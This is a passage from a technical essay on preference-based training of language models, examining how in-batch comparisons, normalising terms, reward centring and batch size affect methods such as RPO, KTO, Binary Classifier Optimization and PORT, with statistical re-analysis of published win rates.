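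Any two of the four rewards are equally likely to be the lowest two, and there are six ways to choose two from four. The chance that the inferred comparison is right is therefore

$$1-\frac{1}{\binom{4}{2}}=\frac{5}{6}$$

whatever the shape of the distribution. A larger minibatch doesn't improve this. With eight pairs, about nine of the 56 inferred comparisons are wrong on average, and with 64 pairs, 672 of 4,032 are wrong.

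If each label has the same independent chance e of being wrong, the probability that an inferred comparison is right falls to 5/6 − 2e/3. At the 16% error rate implied by the agreement between InstructGPT's labellers, this is 73%, compared with 84% for a judged comparison.

The ranking can still be correct despite these mistakes. In a large minibatch, almost every comparison pairs a winner with an independently drawn loser, so by Pukdee and colleagues' earlier result, training on enough data gives the same rewards as training a classifier on separate win and loss labels. When all trajectories are compared against the same population, the wrong comparisons therefore act like label noise, and the learned order is still correct. But the extra comparisons add no new information about human preferences.

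### When contexts differ

The 5/6 figure depends on every trajectory coming from one distribution. In practice, some prompts are easier than others, so their typical rewards differ. Suppose each trajectory's reward is the typical reward for its context plus an individual deviation, and both follow normal distributions. The chance that an inferred comparison is right then depends on how widely contexts vary compared with trajectories in the same context:

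| Spread between contexts ÷ spread within a context | Inferred comparisons that are right |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 83% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 53% |

The figure approaches one half because each pair of prompts contributes two inferred comparisons, and only one is right when every response to prompt A is better than every response to prompt B. A's winner beats B's loser, as assumed, but B's winner doesn't beat A's loser.

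Training on the whole matrix therefore has the same weakness across prompts as the win-or-loss classifier. In the arithmetic and summary example, A, B, C and D would get rewards of 0.8, −0.8, 2.0 and −2.0, which puts both wrong answers above the wordy summary. Training on the matrix sets the missing constant between the prompts as if a given share of wins meant the same thing on both.

### Relative Preference Optimization

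The best-known use of the contrast matrix trains a language model without a separate reward model. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, extended Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model, called the policy, directly on preferences. DPO treats the policy as if it contained a reward model. The implicit reward of response y to prompt x is

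$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here π_θ is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the policy from before preference training. A response has a higher implicit reward if training has made it more likely. β controls how close training keeps the policy to the reference model. Z(x) is a normalising term that depends on the prompt but not the response, so it cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

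Relative Preference Optimization (RPO) calculates the difference in implicit reward for every winner and loser in the matrix, multiplies it by a weight ω, and applies the usual logistic loss. Yin and colleagues tested three weightings:

- **Uniform weighting** gives all the losers in a row the same weight.
- **Diagonal weighting** gives the judged comparison a fixed weight, such as 0.8, and divides the rest equally among the inferred ones.
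- **Similarity weighting** gives more weight to comparisons between related prompts, as measured by a separate model that turns each prompt into an embedding.

The weights in each row add up to one. RPO can also use unpaired data, where the winners and losers in a minibatch come from different prompts and the diagonal of the matrix doesn't contain judged pairs.

Yin and colleagues motivate RPO with two prompts, one about photosynthesis and one about why sunlight matters for plant growth. They argue that a poor answer to the second is also a poor answer to the first. This is plausible, but the loss doesn't measure it, because RPO calculates the probability of the second prompt's loser given the second prompt, never given the first.

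#### What happens to the normalising term

When the prompts differ, Z(x) no longer cancels. It is the reference model's average of e^(r/β) over its possible responses to the prompt:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term β log Z(x), which RPO leaves out, is therefore a kind of average reward for the prompt, with extra weight on the best responses.

The reward model in which zero separated right answers from wrong ones gave "407" a reward of −3.8, "41" −4.6, the tight summary 3.0 and the wordy summary 1.0. If β is 1 and the reference model produces each prompt's two responses equally often, the normalising term is about −4.1 for the arithmetic prompt and 2.4 for the summary prompt. Subtracting this term gives "407" a score of 0.3 and the wordy summary −1.4, so the inferred comparison, that "407" beats the wordy summary, becomes true. But it now means only that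 "407" is good compared with the reference model's arithmetic answers and the wordy summary is poor compared with its summaries.

Leaving out the term can therefore make the inferred comparisons more accurate, but it also changes their meaning. Yin and colleagues instead justify the omission by assuming that similar prompts have similar values of Z(x) and relying on the weights to suppress comparisons between dissimilar prompts. But embeddings mostly capture topic, and prompts on the same topic can differ in difficulty. For example, "What is 17 × 24?" is much harder than "What is 2 × 2?" Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant Z(x) as a limitation and suggest predicting Z(x) with a neural network.

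Training on same-prompt pairs doesn't help to estimate Z(x). *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that DPO gives no incentive to preserve a good estimate of Z(x) because the term cancels. If the term is left out, implicit rewards of 3 and −1 give the same DPO loss as −2 and −6, since the difference is 4 in both cases. The losses would be very different if these responses were compared with another prompt's response.

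#### Does the similarity formula favour related prompts?

The published formula for the weight, before each row is rescaled to add up to one, is

$$\tilde\omega=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\cos(f(x_w),f(x_l))}{\tau}\right)$$

where f gives a prompt's embedding and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights vary. If cos means the ordinary cosine similarity, the formula does the opposite of what the text claims. With τ = 0.5, identical prompts would have a weight of 0.14 and unrelated ones, with a similarity of 0, a weight of 1.

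The accompanying code resolves this by using one minus the cosine similarity. Identical prompts then have a weight of 1, prompts with a similarity of 0.8 have a weight of 0.67, and unrelated prompts have a weight of 0.14. So related prompts do count for more, and the problem is in the notation.

Unrelated prompts still have considerable influence. With eight pairs in the matrix and no related prompts, each judged comparison has 51% of its row's weight, and the seven inferred ones share the other 49%. The judged comparison's share falls as the matrix grows, and would be about 10% with 64 pairs.

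### The win rates

Yin and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4 compared its answers with the preferred responses in the test set:

| Training method | Win rate | Wins out of 256 |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 72.26% | 185 |
| RPO, uniform weighting | 68.36% | 175 |
| RPO, diagonal weighting | 69.92% | 179 |
| RPO, similarity weighting | 78.52% | 201 |
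| RPO, similarity weighting, unpaired data | 75.00% | 192 |

The paper's appendix gives a test sample of 256 prompts, and every win rate in the table matches a whole number of wins out of 256. Each win rate therefore has a standard error between 2.5 and 3 points. Similarity weighting beat DPO by 16 prompts, or 6.3 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 3.8 points, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. Both models probably answered the same prompts, which could make the comparison more precise, but checking this requires the result for each prompt.

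The gap between similarity and uniform weighting is more convincing, at 10.2 points, or about 2.6 standard errors. It fits the earlier calculation, because comparisons between unrelated prompts are most likely to be wrong. Uniform and diagonal weighting did slightly worse than DPO, but both differences are well within the noise.

Similarity weighting also beat DPO in other tests. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general instructions, its win rate was 38.88%, against 30.84% for DPO. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, all nine combinations of embedding model and temperature beat DPO on the Anthropic data, by 1.6 to 5.1 points. On summarisation, the gain over DPO was only 1.2 points, or about three prompts if that test also used 256 prompts.

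#### The batch-size test

Each graphics processor (GPU) builds its own contrast matrix from the pairs it holds. A total batch of 64 pairs on eight GPUs therefore gives eight matrices of 64 comparisons each, not one matrix of 4,096. Yin and colleagues varied the number of pairs per GPU. The last two columns below are calculations that assume eight GPUs with one matrix each per update, and no related prompts:

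| Pairs per GPU | Win rate | Total batch | Weight on the judged comparison |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 71.48% | 16 | 88% |
| 4 | 74.60% | 32 | 71% |
| 6 | 74.61% | 48 | 60% |
| 8 | 78.52% | 64 | 51% |

Yin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the richer set of comparisons in a larger matrix. The evidence for a steady rise is weak. The middle two win rates both correspond to 191 wins out of 256, and the smallest and largest matrices differ by 18 wins, which is less than two standard errors.

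The total batch size probably changed too. The paper doesn't report keeping it at 64, and six pairs per GPU can't add up to 64 because 64 isn't a multiple of six. If the total rose from 16 to 64, one pass through 170,000 comparisons took about 10,600 updates in the first run and 2,700 in the last. A better test would keep the total batch at 64 and divide it into matrices of different sizes, so every run has the same number of updates.

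#### A possible effect of β

RPO's weights also change β, because they multiply the reward difference inside the logistic function:

$$L_{ij}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\omega_{ij}\,\beta\,(h_{w,i}-h_{l,j})\right),\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A judged comparison with a weight of 0.51 and a β of 0.1 has the same loss as an ordinary DPO comparison with a β of 0.051. This could matter because DPO's win rate fell sharply as β rose. The table arranges the published results by the β that acts on each judged comparison, again assuming eight pairs per GPU and no related prompts:

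| Method | Stated β | β for judged comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RPO | 0.1 | 0.05 | 78.52% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.10 | 72.26% |
| RPO | 0.5 | 0.26 | 68.36% |
| RPO | 0.8 | 0.41 | 63.67% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.50 | 64.85% |
| DPO | 0.8 | 0.80 | 58.59% |

The win rates of both methods fall steadily down the table, with one exception that is well within the noise. RPO's advantage could therefore come largely from a lower β rather than the extra comparisons. The same explanation fits the batch-size test, where larger matrices reduced the weight on judged comparisons. Running DPO with a β of 0.05 would test this directly, but Yin and colleagues report no run below 0.1.

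Uniform and diagonal weighting also lower β, but neither beat DPO, which counts against this explanation. Uniform weighting may have lowered β too far, to 0.0125. It is also unclear whether it lowered β to that value, because the paper describes a weight of 1/8 for every comparison, but the published code uses a weight of 1 when there are no embeddings.

When the weight is inside the logistic function, a small weight makes an inferred comparison push less at first, but it also makes the push fade more slowly as the difference in h grows. With β = 0.1 and eight unrelated prompts, the seven inferred comparisons together start with almost the same push as the judged one. Once every difference in h has reached 40, they together push more than three times as hard as the judged one.

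### The same method for images

*Diffusion-RPO* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to text-to-image models. It moves the weight outside the logistic function because this worked better, and this change also removes the effect on β. The weights are computed from one minus the cosine similarity between combined embeddings of the prompt and image.

They trained two versions of Stable Diffusion on human preferences between images and scored the results with existing reward models. On a standard set of prompts, the larger version scored 28.66 on HPSv2, one of these reward models, compared with 28.08 for the corresponding DPO method. The smaller version scored 27.37, compared with 27.23. Training the smaller version on only the preferred images scored higher than both, at 27.88.

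Comparisons across prompts probably contributed little to the gain on the smaller version. That gain came at a temperature of 0.01. At that temperature, if one comparison's distance is 0.1 greater than another's, it gets 0.005% of the other's weight. Raising the temperature to 2 gave the inferred comparisons more influence and lowered the score to 27.18, slightly below DPO. Gu and colleagues also downloaded the DPO model instead of training it themselves, so other differences in training may explain the gain.

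A second experiment gave the opposite result. For each of three visual styles, Gu and colleagues built 10,000 pairs by editing an image into the style and labelling the edited version as preferred over the original. They measured the distance between the trained model's images and the preferred ones, where lower is better. For the Van Gogh style, the distance fell from 31.96 at a temperature of 0.01 to 13.25 at a temperature of 5, where the weights are nearly uniform. The distance for DPO was 47.47.

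In the style experiment, every winner has the desired style and every original image lacks it, so by construction each winner is also better than the losers from other pairs. In the experiment with ordinary human preferences, an image can win merely because its opponent was worse, so it may not be better than the losers from other pairs.

### Using the batch without inventing labels

A more recent paper, *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), avoids some of these problems by changing which responses it compares. It studies models that answer questions about images. Some earlier methods train such a model to make an answer more likely with the original image than with an altered one. The two images are different contexts, so their normalising terms don't cancel, but those methods drop the terms anyway.

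Liu and colleagues instead compare two answers to one image, then compare the same two answers to a similar image. If one photograph shows two dogs and another shows three, "two dogs" should beat "three dogs" for the first and lose to it for the second. Each comparison stays within one context, so the normalising term cancels. RPO's photosynthesis example uses similar reasoning, because each answer is judged as a response to the other context. The approach is most useful when the contexts are similar, since training a model to prefer "407" to an article summary as an answer to "17 × 24" would teach it little. The full method outperformed earlier ones on five tests of hallucination, but its loss has three other parts, so the overall gain doesn't measure the effect of this correction alone.

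For reward models, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, build the full matrix but train only on the judged comparisons. They use the matrix to set a margin μ for each pair, which the winner's lead has to exceed before the loss becomes small:

$$L_i=-\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,w_i)-r(x_i,l_i)-\mu_i\big)$$

The margin is meant to be larger for pairs that are harder to tell apart. Its size depends on the similarity and current reward gaps between the pair's winner and all the losers in the minibatch. The other prompts can therefore change how strongly the model learns from a label without adding new labels. Li and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than several existing ones. The margins still depend on reward gaps between prompts, which the judged comparisons don't determine.

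Winners and losers from different prompts can also be matched by sorting. For unpaired data, *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) sorts the winners in a minibatch by implicit reward, sorts the losers separately, and compares the lowest winner with the lowest loser, the second lowest with the second lowest, and so on. Eight winners and eight losers then give eight comparisons, instead of the 64 that would come from comparing every winner with every loser.

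If the winners and losers came from correctly judged pairs, sorting each group by true reward and matching them by rank never produces a false comparison. The k lowest winners each beat their own loser, so at least k losers are worse than the k-th lowest winner, and the k-th lowest loser must be one of them. This holds however much the contexts differ, and with or without the normalising term. During training, the program has to sort by the policy's current implicit rewards, so an individual match may still be wrong.

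The sorted comparisons are safer because they constrain the reward model less. In the arithmetic and summary example, all three original reward models satisfy them, including the one that scores both wrong answers above both accurate summaries.

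## Can a minibatch supply the missing zero point?

A training method needs a reference value to call a trajectory good or bad. Pairwise comparisons don't determine that value, so several methods calculate one from the rest of the minibatch. The resulting zero point is usually only a convention, because it shows how a trajectory compares with the others in the minibatch, which may all be good or all be useless.

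### Centring the scores

The oldest approach is to shift the scores after computing them. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to average zero in 2017, and researchers still do much the same. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on software engineering agents, fits Bradley-Terry scores to an agent's attempts at a task. It re-centres the scores after every step of the fit because later calculations use only their relative values. Statisticians call a rule that makes the scores unique an identifiability assumption, and Sun and colleagues cite work comparing the theory of the Bradley-Terry model under different assumptions of this kind.

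Centring adds no information about quality. Suppose four accurate summaries have rewards of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and four wrong answers have rewards of −8, −7, −6 and −5. Subtracting the mean from each set gives both sets the same scores: −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Two of the wrong answers now have positive scores, and two of the accurate summaries have negative scores.

Information about quality has to come from somewhere else. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compares only attempts with the same outcome, so the outcome can show whether an attempt worked and the comparisons need only rank attempts within each outcome.

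A zero is also easier to interpret when it refers to something outside the batch. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shifts the test scores so that the language model's average before preference training is zero. A positive average after training then means that training improved the model, although its answers may still be poor.

#### The average of a group

Reinforcement learning methods for language models often use a group's average as the zero. They sample several responses to one prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each and divide by the standard deviation:

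$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Take four responses with rewards of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. Their values of A are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the reward model mistakenly gives the last response 5.0, the values become −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and 1.73. The third response's A has switched from positive to negative, even though its reward is still 1.4.

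*SoliReward* (2025), which studies reward models for video generation, describes this problem. An unusually high score leads to a large positive A, and the video model overfits to whatever produced the score. Adding ties to the reward model's training data reduced A for the top-ranked videos. This makes the reference value less fragile, but about half of a typical group will still count as better than average, however good or bad the group is.

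### Penalties that pull rewards towards zero

Centring can also be part of the training loss. Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation penalises a reward model when the rewards in a minibatch don't add up to zero, to discourage extreme rewards. One simple penalty is the square of the minibatch's average reward.

The table applies two kinds of centring to the three reward models from the arithmetic and summary example. The first three columns of scores subtract the average of all four trajectories. The last column centres each pair separately:

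| Trajectory | Model 1, batch | Model 2, batch | Model 3, batch | Any model, pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A: "407" (wrong, wins) | −0.2 | 2.3 | −2.7 | 0.4 |
| B: "41" (wrong, loses) | −1.0 | 1.5 | −3.5 | −0.4 |
| C: tight summary (accurate, wins) | 1.6 | −0.9 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| D: wordy summary (accurate, loses) | −0.4 | −2.9 | 2.1 | −1.0 |

Centring the batch doesn't change the disagreement between the models: Model 2 still scores both wrong answers above both accurate summaries. Centring each pair removes the disagreement, but it makes every winner positive and every loser negative. This is version (a) of the claim about batches, and it gives the wrong answer "407" a positive score.

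Batch size determines which kind of centring the penalty resembles. Write m for the midpoint of a pair, (r_w + r_l)/2. If the midpoints in the dataset have mean μ and variance v, a minibatch of B random pairs has an expected squared average of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\bar m_B^2\big]=\mu^2+\frac{v}{B}$$

The first term fixes the overall average at zero. The second also draws the midpoints of different pairs together, as though the average response were equally good for every prompt. This second term has its full strength in a minibatch of one pair and 1/64 of that strength in a minibatch of 64, so the loss penalizes differences between prompts more in smaller minibatches, even though the labels are the same.

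Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tested the pairwise version on reward models for responses to images and text. Their penalty is

$$\lambda\cdot\text{mean}\big((r_w+r_l)^2\big)$$

This penalty squares each term before averaging, so its expected value is the same at every batch size. They trained on about 200,000 comparisons and varied λ from 0 to 0.1. Performance generally fell as λ rose, so they left the penalty out of their final model.

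In principle, a pair's midpoint can move without changing the gap between the two rewards, so the penalty need not affect how well the model fits the labels. But a shared network can't move every midpoint independently, so fitting the penalty probably made the model fit the labels less well. The tests measured how often the model ranked responses to the same query correctly, so they could detect this harm but not any benefit from having rewards on a steadier scale.

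### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on examples labelled desirable or undesirable, without pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, an account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than in absolute terms, and losses affect them more than gains of the same size. In the experiments behind the theory, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

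KTO keeps the reference point but replaces the original value curve, which caused numerical problems, with the logistic function. Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret DPO as measuring the winner against a single reference, the loser. KTO instead assumes that people judge a response against everything the policy might have produced.

#### From pairs to labels

For a dataset of comparisons, training works as follows:

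1. The program splits each pair into two examples. In the arithmetic pair, "407" becomes desirable and "41" undesirable. The software described in Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* does this automatically, so n comparisons become 2n examples.
2. It calculates h, the logarithm of how much more likely the response is under the policy than under the reference model.
3. It gives each prompt a response from elsewhere in the batch and calculates h for these mismatched combinations. The arithmetic question might get an article summary as its answer. The average of these values estimates the reference point, z₀.
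4. It compares each real example with z₀, using the loss

$$L=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(h-z_0))\big] & \text{if desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-h))\big] & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U can compensate for a large imbalance between the two kinds of example. Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1, and four mismatched combinations have h values of −1, 3, 0 and 2. Then z₀ is 1. If "407" has an h of 5, its loss is 1 − σ(0.4), or 0.40. If "41" has an h of −1, its loss is 1 − σ(0.2), or 0.45. Training lowers these losses by making "407" more likely and "41" less likely.

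#### What the reference point measures

In theory, z₀ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model. It measures how far training has moved the policy and doesn't set a standard of quality for responses. Before the first update, the two models are identical, so every h is zero and so is z₀, regardless of how good the responses in the batch are.

Only the label determines whether a response counts as good. Labels contain absolute information if people approved or rejected each response on its own. If a program made the labels by splitting comparisons, "desirable" means only that the response won its comparison. The loss is the same in both cases, and z₀ can't turn one kind of label into the other.

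The mismatched responses also differ from those in the definition. The KL divergence averages h over the policy's own responses to a prompt, whereas the batch supplies responses written for other prompts. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another preference optimisation method, describes z₀ as "effectively the KL divergence" for this reason. A larger batch gives a steadier average of the mismatched values, but it still pairs prompts with atypical answers, such as "What is 17 × 24?" with an article summary. The average of a few mismatched values can also be negative, which a true KL divergence never is.

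#### How well it works

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when both learned from the same comparisons. KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples, and its success didn't depend on the data coming from comparisons.

An earlier experiment in their paper used cruder absolute labels. They gave every winner a reward of +1 and every loser −1, as Xu and colleagues later did in control tasks, and trained with an offline version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The results matched DPO for six of seven language models but were clearly worse for the largest, which had 30 billion parameters.

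This is weaker support for splitting pairs than it seems. Among models with up to 7 billion parameters, none of the preference methods did much better than ordinary fine-tuning, so matching DPO there was easy. The evaluation also measured the quality of the final language model's answers, which can improve even if many individual labels are wrong in an absolute sense.

#### Small batches

Hugging Face recommends processing at least four examples per step, with an effective batch of 16 to 128. The effective batch is all the examples that contribute to one update, which may be spread over several steps when memory is short. Sixteen steps of two examples and one step of 32 have the same effective batch, but the first estimates z₀ from two examples at a time, which gives a poor estimate according to the documentation.

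The same software offers a loss that raises the likelihood of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones without estimating z₀ from the batch. Hugging Face recommends this loss when developers believe the desirable responses are better than the model's usual output, but a set of comparisons doesn't show whether they are.

### The midpoint between winners and losers

Binary Classifier Optimization takes its reference value from the labelled examples themselves. Like the win-or-loss classifier, it trains each example's score as the logit of a good-or-bad label. It first subtracts a reward shift, the midpoint between the average desirable score and the average undesirable score:

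$$\delta=\tfrac12\big(\bar r_{\text{desirable}}+\bar r_{\text{undesirable}}\big)$$

For a single pair, this shift minimizes the classification loss. For "407" and "41", which score 1.2 and 0.4, it is the 0.8 subtracted in the earlier example.

When a minibatch contains equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples, δ is the average of all the scores. With unequal numbers, the two can differ. If nine desirable examples score 2 and one undesirable example scores 0, the average is 1.8 but the midpoint δ is 1.0. δ therefore doesn't move just because one label is more common. But the single undesirable example determines half of δ, so a minibatch with few examples of either kind gives a noisy estimate.

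KTO's z₀ depends on how much more likely the policy has made some mismatched responses, while the reward shift δ depends on the scores of the labelled responses. If all the winners and losers become more likely by the same factor, δ rises by as much as their scores do, and the classification loss doesn't change.

### Why these losses depend on batch size

The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gives an unbiased gradient at every batch size. A loss that uses an in-batch estimate can give a biased one, because the estimate passes through a nonlinear function, and the average of a nonlinear function usually differs from its value at the average input.

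Suppose β is 0.1 and the mismatched responses have h values of 0 and 40 equally often, so a very large batch would set z₀ to 20. A desirable response with an h of 40 should then have a loss of 1 − σ(2), or 0.119. With only one mismatched response, z₀ is either 0 or 40. The loss is 0.018 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, which average 0.259. Larger batches come closer to the right value:

| Mismatched responses in the batch | Average z₀ | Average loss |
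|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 0.259 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.189 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.156 |
| 16 | 20 | 0.129 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 0.119 |

The estimate of z₀ is correct on average in every row, but the loss isn't, and the loss's error roughly halves each time the batch doubles. Training for longer on small batches doesn't remove this error, because averaging over more of them only gives a more precise estimate of 0.259.

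The direction of the error depends on the response. For a desirable response with an h of 0, a single mismatched response lowers the average loss from 0.881 to 0.741. For one with an h of 20, the average loss is correct, but the push on the response is too weak because the slope of the logistic function averages 0.105 when it should be 0.25, its maximum. Noise in the reference point therefore weakens the push on responses close to it.

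This example is deliberately extreme. If the mismatched values were 15 and 25, using just one of them would give an average loss of 0.129, an error of 0.010. The error is negligible when training starts, because every h is close to zero. It can grow as the policy moves away from the reference model and the mismatched values spread out.

A running average over several minibatches reduces the noise without using more memory. In NormBT, Xie and colleagues combine 90% of the old average with 10% of the latest minibatch's average. If the minibatches are independent and the quantity being averaged isn't changing, the running average has 1/19 of the variance of a single minibatch's estimate. The same approach could reduce the noise in an estimated zero point, although the older values may be out of date.

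### Tests with different batch sizes

Few papers report results for these methods at several batch sizes. Two papers that report them pool different things, and only one of the two calculates a reference value for rewards.

#### Pooling responses to estimate a normalising term

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, train a language model to imitate responses, with more weight on those that an existing reward model scores highly. The weight for response y to prompt x is

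$$w(x,y)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here Z(x) is the same normalising term that Relative Preference Optimization leaves out. It acts as a reference value, because a response has a weight above 1 if its exponentiated reward is higher than the reference model's average for that prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the prompt's undetermined constant cancels. The weights are always positive, so training imitates a bad response less but never directly lowers its probability.

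To estimate Z(x), the method treats all B responses in a small batch as answers to x:

$$\hat Z(x_i)=\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{r(x_i,y_j)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x_i)$$

With eight prompts and eight responses, the reward model scores 64 combinations. Du and colleagues calculate these scores before training and keep the same batches throughout, so each response is batched with the same seven others on every pass through the data. Any error those seven responses cause doesn't average out in later passes.

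The formula assumes that the responses are spread uniformly over all possible texts, but in a real batch only one response answers the prompt and the rest answer other prompts. Suppose the reference model answers "407" to the arithmetic question 5% of the time and has almost no chance of answering with an article summary. In a batch of two, the estimate is then almost exactly half of e^(r/β) × 0.05, where r is the reward for "407". Dividing e^(r/β) by this gives a weight of 40 whatever the reward, so the formula, taken literally, cancels the reward it was meant to normalise. The weights would also be extremely large for long responses, so a working program presumably rescales the probabilities, which could weaken the cancellation.

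Du and colleagues tested three batch sizes by training Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They also tried a more direct estimate, with eight responses sampled from the reference model for each prompt. The tests cover general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and varied reasoning tasks (BBH):

| Responses used for the estimate | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH | Average |
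|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 from the batch | 69.59 | 72.55 | 65.24 | 62.57 | 67.49 |
| 4 from the batch | 69.09 | 75.44 | 68.29 | 60.32 | 68.28 |
| 8 from the batch | 69.11 | 74.30 | 68.90 | 61.35 | 68.42 |
| 8 sampled for each prompt | 67.83 | 75.97 | 65.85 | 63.66 | 68.32 |

The average rose by 0.93 points as batches grew from two responses to eight, and only 0.14 of that came after four. Almost all of the gain came from HumanEval, which has 164 problems. The model solved 107 of them with batches of two, 112 with four and 113 with eight. Changes on the other three tests nearly cancelled out. Batches of two did best on MMLU, and they did better than the larger batches on BBH.

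The variance of the estimate fell sharply as the batch grew from two to eight, but the estimates could still be consistently wrong. The more direct estimate should avoid the problem of mismatched responses, yet its average was almost the same. Du and colleagues conclude that the in-batch estimate, which takes less compute, is good enough. The averages might also be close because the final scores hardly depend on Z(x), in which case the test would be weak evidence of how accurately a batch can estimate it.

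#### Pooling tokens to rank them

Zhu and colleagues designed PORT for preference data with many wrong labels. It changes DPO by giving different weights to different tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The program pools the probabilities of all the tokens in a batch, from winners and losers alike, and finds each token's percentile in this pool. It then compares the winner's and loser's tokens at the same position t:

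$$w_t=\gamma\exp\big(-\rho(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big)$$

F is the percentile as a fraction between 0 and 1, and the published settings are γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3. If the winner's token is at the 80th percentile and the loser's is at the 30th, the weight is 1.74. If the percentiles are swapped, the weight falls to 1.29, because an unexpectedly likely token in the losing response may indicate a wrong label.

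Percentiles depend only on order, so PORT doesn't estimate a zero point. The weights are always positive, between 1.11 and 2.02. They can make a comparison count for less, but they can't change a winner into a loser or show that both responses are bad.

Zhu and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters at three batch sizes. Its win rate, as judged by GPT, was 39.1% with one pair per batch, 42.8% with four and 44.3% with 16. They conclude that a few pairs are enough to estimate the percentiles. With one pair, a token's percentile depends entirely on the wording of two responses, so a common word may rank low just because those responses are predictable.

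The exponential itself probably introduces little bias. With ρ at 0.3, a standard deviation of 0.3 in the difference between percentiles would raise the average weight by only about 0.4%. Noise in the individual weights more likely caused the drop. The optimiser may also have contributed, since batches of one give 16 times as many updates per pass as batches of 16 unless the program combines several batches before each update. Running ordinary DPO at the same three sizes would separate these effects, because its loss does not pool information across the batch.

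## How many opponents does a win rate need before it works as a score?

A training method can score each trajectory by the share of batch members it beats. If one trajectory is clearly better than another, comparing each with 16 opponents is usually enough to give the better one a higher score, provided the opponents come from the same population. If the populations differ, the scores aren't comparable, however many opponents each trajectory faces.

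### The error that shrinks with more opponents

Suppose a trajectory has marginal win probability m and meets K independent opponents once each. Its share of wins is correct on average, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{K}}\ \le\ \frac{0.5}{\sqrt K}$$

The largest error occurs when m is one half. Halving the error takes four times as many opponents. The table also shows how often the scores would correctly order two trajectories with marginal win probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6:

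| Opponents for each trajectory | Largest standard error | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5 | 36.0% | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 59.4% | 23.2% | 17.4% |
| 16 | 0.125 | 83.5% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| 64 | 0.063 | 98.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Part of this error comes from noisy labels and part from which opponents happen to be drawn. For example, if a trajectory is worth 1 and its opponents are drawn at random from trajectories worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, its win rate over four opponents with one label each has a standard error of 0.25. Unlimited labels against the same four opponents would still leave an error of 0.12, because those opponents might be unusually strong or weak.

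Reinforcement learning can tolerate much of this noise because each update averages over many trajectories, so errors in their scores partly cancel. The errors don't cancel this way when someone uses the scores to pick the best trajectory from one batch.

### The error that remains

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a trajectory worth 1 wins 73% of the time against opponents worth 0 and 27% of the time against opponents worth 2. With 10,000 opponents in each batch, each win rate would be accurate to about half a percentage point, but the two would still differ by about 46 points.

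If both batches are random samples from one population, larger batches even out differences in opponent strength. Larger batches don't help when the two come from different prompts or stages of training. A trajectory that scores 0.73 against an early policy may score 0.27 against a later one only because its opponents have improved.

The average score can't show that improvement either. When every trajectory in a group of G is compared with every other, each has G − 1 comparisons and the group has G(G − 1)/2 wins in total. The average win rate is therefore always one half, however good the trajectories are.

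### Self-play with a moving population

Some researchers want the population to move. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduce Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which rewards each trajectory by the proportion of the policy's other trajectories it beats. In control tasks it works as follows:

1. The agent produces a new trajectory.
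2. A judge compares it with each trajectory in a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100 of them.
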